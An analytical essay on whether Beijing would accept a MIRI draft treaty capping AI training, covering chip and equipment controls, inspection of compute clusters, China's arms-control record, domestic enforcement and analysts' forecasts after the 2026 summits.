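Beijing set out its terms most fully in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In the passage that MIRI quotes, it backed UN talks on an international institution. It also declared that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In Chinese diplomacy, "unilateral coercive measures" of this kind usually means American chip controls.

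| Chinese term | What the MIRI draft provides | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A UN framework | A council that starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto | Poor, though China would be Washington's equal |
| Equal rights to develop AI | One training cap for all members; no chip sales to non-members without special approval | Equal for new models, unequal for existing ones |
| No chip controls | Members can normally buy AI chips; sales of chipmaking equipment need the agreement of the whole council | Better than now for chips, poor for equipment |

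Beijing might accept a ceiling negotiated outside the UN. Negotiating one within the UN would be hard because many governments have other priorities for AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A two-country council would also give China a veto over every policy decision. But it would embarrass Beijing, which claims to speak for developing countries, because China would be helping the United States deny chips to any that did not join.

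Equal rights are a harder problem. Under the draft, companies in both countries could keep selling the models they had on the day of signing, but a Chinese company that was behind could not train a new one large enough to catch up. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead with new models, but its companies would keep the advantage they already had. Chinese critics who accuse Americans of locking in an existing lead would see this arrangement as an example.

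The provisions on chips are more generous than current American policy in one respect, because a Chinese company that accepted monitoring could normally buy Nvidia's AI chips. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment because a country could join, build factories that produce chips for many years, and then withdraw. Washington could therefore keep blocking sales of the Dutch lithography machines that China lacks. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and ways of making them, and lets the council limit how many chips the world produces each year. China is spending heavily to catch up in chip manufacturing, so these may be the articles it finds least acceptable.

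Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. If a published model came close to the ceiling, someone else could push it over with further training, so negotiators might want to restrict publication. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to limit China's competitiveness.

The terms could avoid making an American lead permanent. A ceiling well above both countries' best models would let China catch up, and freer sales of chips and equipment would help it do so. Washington would have to make most of the concessions, and few Americans are offering to make them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to "some constraints on China's development of AI" and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible.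 Even Salib, who wants a mutual deal, would have Washington threaten China to get it. This premise therefore fails on the terms that Americans have put forward so far.

### What inspectors would have to see

AI chips are easier to track than most things governments have tried to control. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and large training runs need thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 leading chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

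The draft would still require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared work.

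A ceiling that left commercial AI free would require less searching, because small clusters could not reach it, at least until training methods improved. But inspectors would find it harder to judge what counts as a violation. Under the MIRI draft, almost any large training run is a violation. Under a higher ceiling, companies would carry out many large runs legally, and inspectors would have to tell a permitted coding model from a forbidden one trained with similar equipment and code. To do that, they would have to examine commercial secrets more closely.

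Self-improvement is even harder to check. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the training of a new model is much easier than proving that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. They worried less about this in August 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to such research. Companies such as Zhipu have since used agents to improve their own systems, so an inspector would need to read the agents' records as well as count chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that verification can work for ever, because they expect better algorithms eventually to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

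The draft also makes concessions on inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the council had agreed unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each veto an inspection of their own laboratories. This veto makes the draft easier to sign but less reassuring. The draft partly compensates by letting each country use its own satellites and intercepted signals, and by committing members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Beijing would probably resist the asylum provision, which would let foreign governments shelter Chinese researchers who revealed a state project.

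### China's arms control record

China has accepted foreign inspectors before. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former production sites and has let international inspectors into its chemical industry hundreds of times. The convention applies the same rules to every member, and China's defence did not depend on the weapons it gave up. The convention also allows inspections of suspected sites at short notice, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. The MIRI draft relies on this procedure as a precedent. China's record shows that it will accept routine visits to declared sites, but tells us little about how it would react to a surprise inspection.

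The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty negotiations are less encouraging. Chinese diplomats objected to inspections based on other countries' intelligence, which they associated with spying, and wanted to require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council for any inspection. They settled for 30 of 51 votes. An AI treaty that depended heavily on American intelligence would probably meet the same objection, and Chinese negotiators might well insist on keeping the veto in the MIRI draft.

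China has a mixed record of accepting arms limits while it is behind. Beijing denounced the partial test ban of 1963 as a fraud by the existing nuclear powers and exploded its first bomb the following year. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, long after it had become one of the five nuclear states that the treaty recognises. It has refused to join talks with the United States and Russia on warhead numbers. In early 2025 it had about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile. In 2020 its chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said China would take part the next day if the Americans reduced their arsenal to China's level.

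China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after conducting 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It had just completed a final series, so its generals could accept a ban that preserved the American lead in testing. Neither country has ratified the treaty. American officials have since suggested that China's test site may be more active than it should be, which China denies. The treaty's worldwide network of sensors has not ended suspicion about very small explosions.

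A closer parallel may be the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early, though it bans the use and transfer of such weapons, not research on them. In 1995, a Chinese state arms company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight, yet China joined the protocol in 1998. But the protocol has no inspections, and the weapon Beijing gave up was minor, while superintelligence could be the most powerful technology either country ever builds.

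Fu's condition suggests that China might accept a ceiling if it left both countries equal. A treaty on warheads would limit China to hundreds while the United States kept thousands. Neither country has a superintelligence, so a ban would leave both at zero. But the country with more chips could reach superintelligence sooner if it abandoned the ban. China would therefore have reason to ask for limits on American computing power as well, which the United States would dislike as much as China dislikes chip controls.

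Inspectors could probably monitor large clusters in a way Beijing would tolerate, if the rules applied equally to all parties and China kept some control over access. Nobody has demonstrated an adequate method for monitoring research done by AI systems already in use.

### Enforcement inside China

The Chinese state already decides which chatbots may launch through its filing system, and it could extend that power to training. It would have relatively few people to watch, and an official could know almost every Chinese researcher able to lead a frontier project by name. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 177 on Alibaba's Qwen3 paper and 168 on Moonshot's Kimi K2 paper. They put the technical staff of the world's leading AI companies at around 5,000.

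Finding the chips may be harder than finding the people. When Beijing banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, China's measured share of the world's mining fell to nearly zero that summer. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that it was back to about a fifth by the following January, because miners were operating in secret. Mining can be spread over many small sites, so it is easier to hide than a frontier training run. But the episode shows that provincial officials and power companies do not always carry out a ban on profitable computing.

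American export controls have made the problem worse. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies have bought Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies and trained models in Southeast Asian data centres. Executives who hid chips from Washington might be slow to register them with a body that included American inspectors. A treaty would probably need an amnesty for anyone who declared smuggled chips, and Washington might object to that.

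Beijing could very probably stop Alibaba or Zhipu from openly training a forbidden model. Companies depend on the state for licences, electricity and capital, and their executives know how regulators punished technology firms that defied them earlier in the decade. Beijing is less certain to restrain itself. If the army or the Ministry of State Security ran a secret project, the officials responsible for enforcement would have little power over it, and might be protecting it. Other countries would therefore have to rely on their own means of detecting state projects.

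### Analysts who expect a refusal

Many Chinese and American observers think Beijing is unlikely to accept such a ceiling, but they are often talking about different proposals. Su told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. That judgement is about who would write the rules, and Beijing might respond differently to rules it had helped write.

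The Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026, *Global Times*) think Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse a moratorium share the aim of containing China. If Beijing believed this, it would see even a fair American offer as a trick. But the same experts want major economies to coordinate more, so they do not reject joint rules altogether.

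On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander think it is a mistake to aim for a treaty now. They propose that technical experts exchange methods for testing models and preventing misuse, and that governments consider red lines only after trust has recovered. If self-improvement moves as fast as some researchers expect, following this advice could mean that companies cross the ceiling before governments agree on it. MacCarthy and Schonander could reply that premature negotiations might collapse and end the expert exchanges too. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and building up in stages.

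Other Americans are less sure of the outcome. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) appeared before the Washington summit, and its full headline adds "Don't count them out either." jacquesthibs reports that in November, after the Shenzhen summit, Trump spoke of an agreement with Xi on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting gives little further detail, and Trump has used "guardrails" for measures that would not limit capability.

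The most pessimistic forecast, from the Shandong columnist Chen Xia, has held up well so far. Before the September summit he told readers to expect "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concession on export controls or access to technology. He also predicted, according to Asia Times, that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the midterm elections on 3 November. The summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls.
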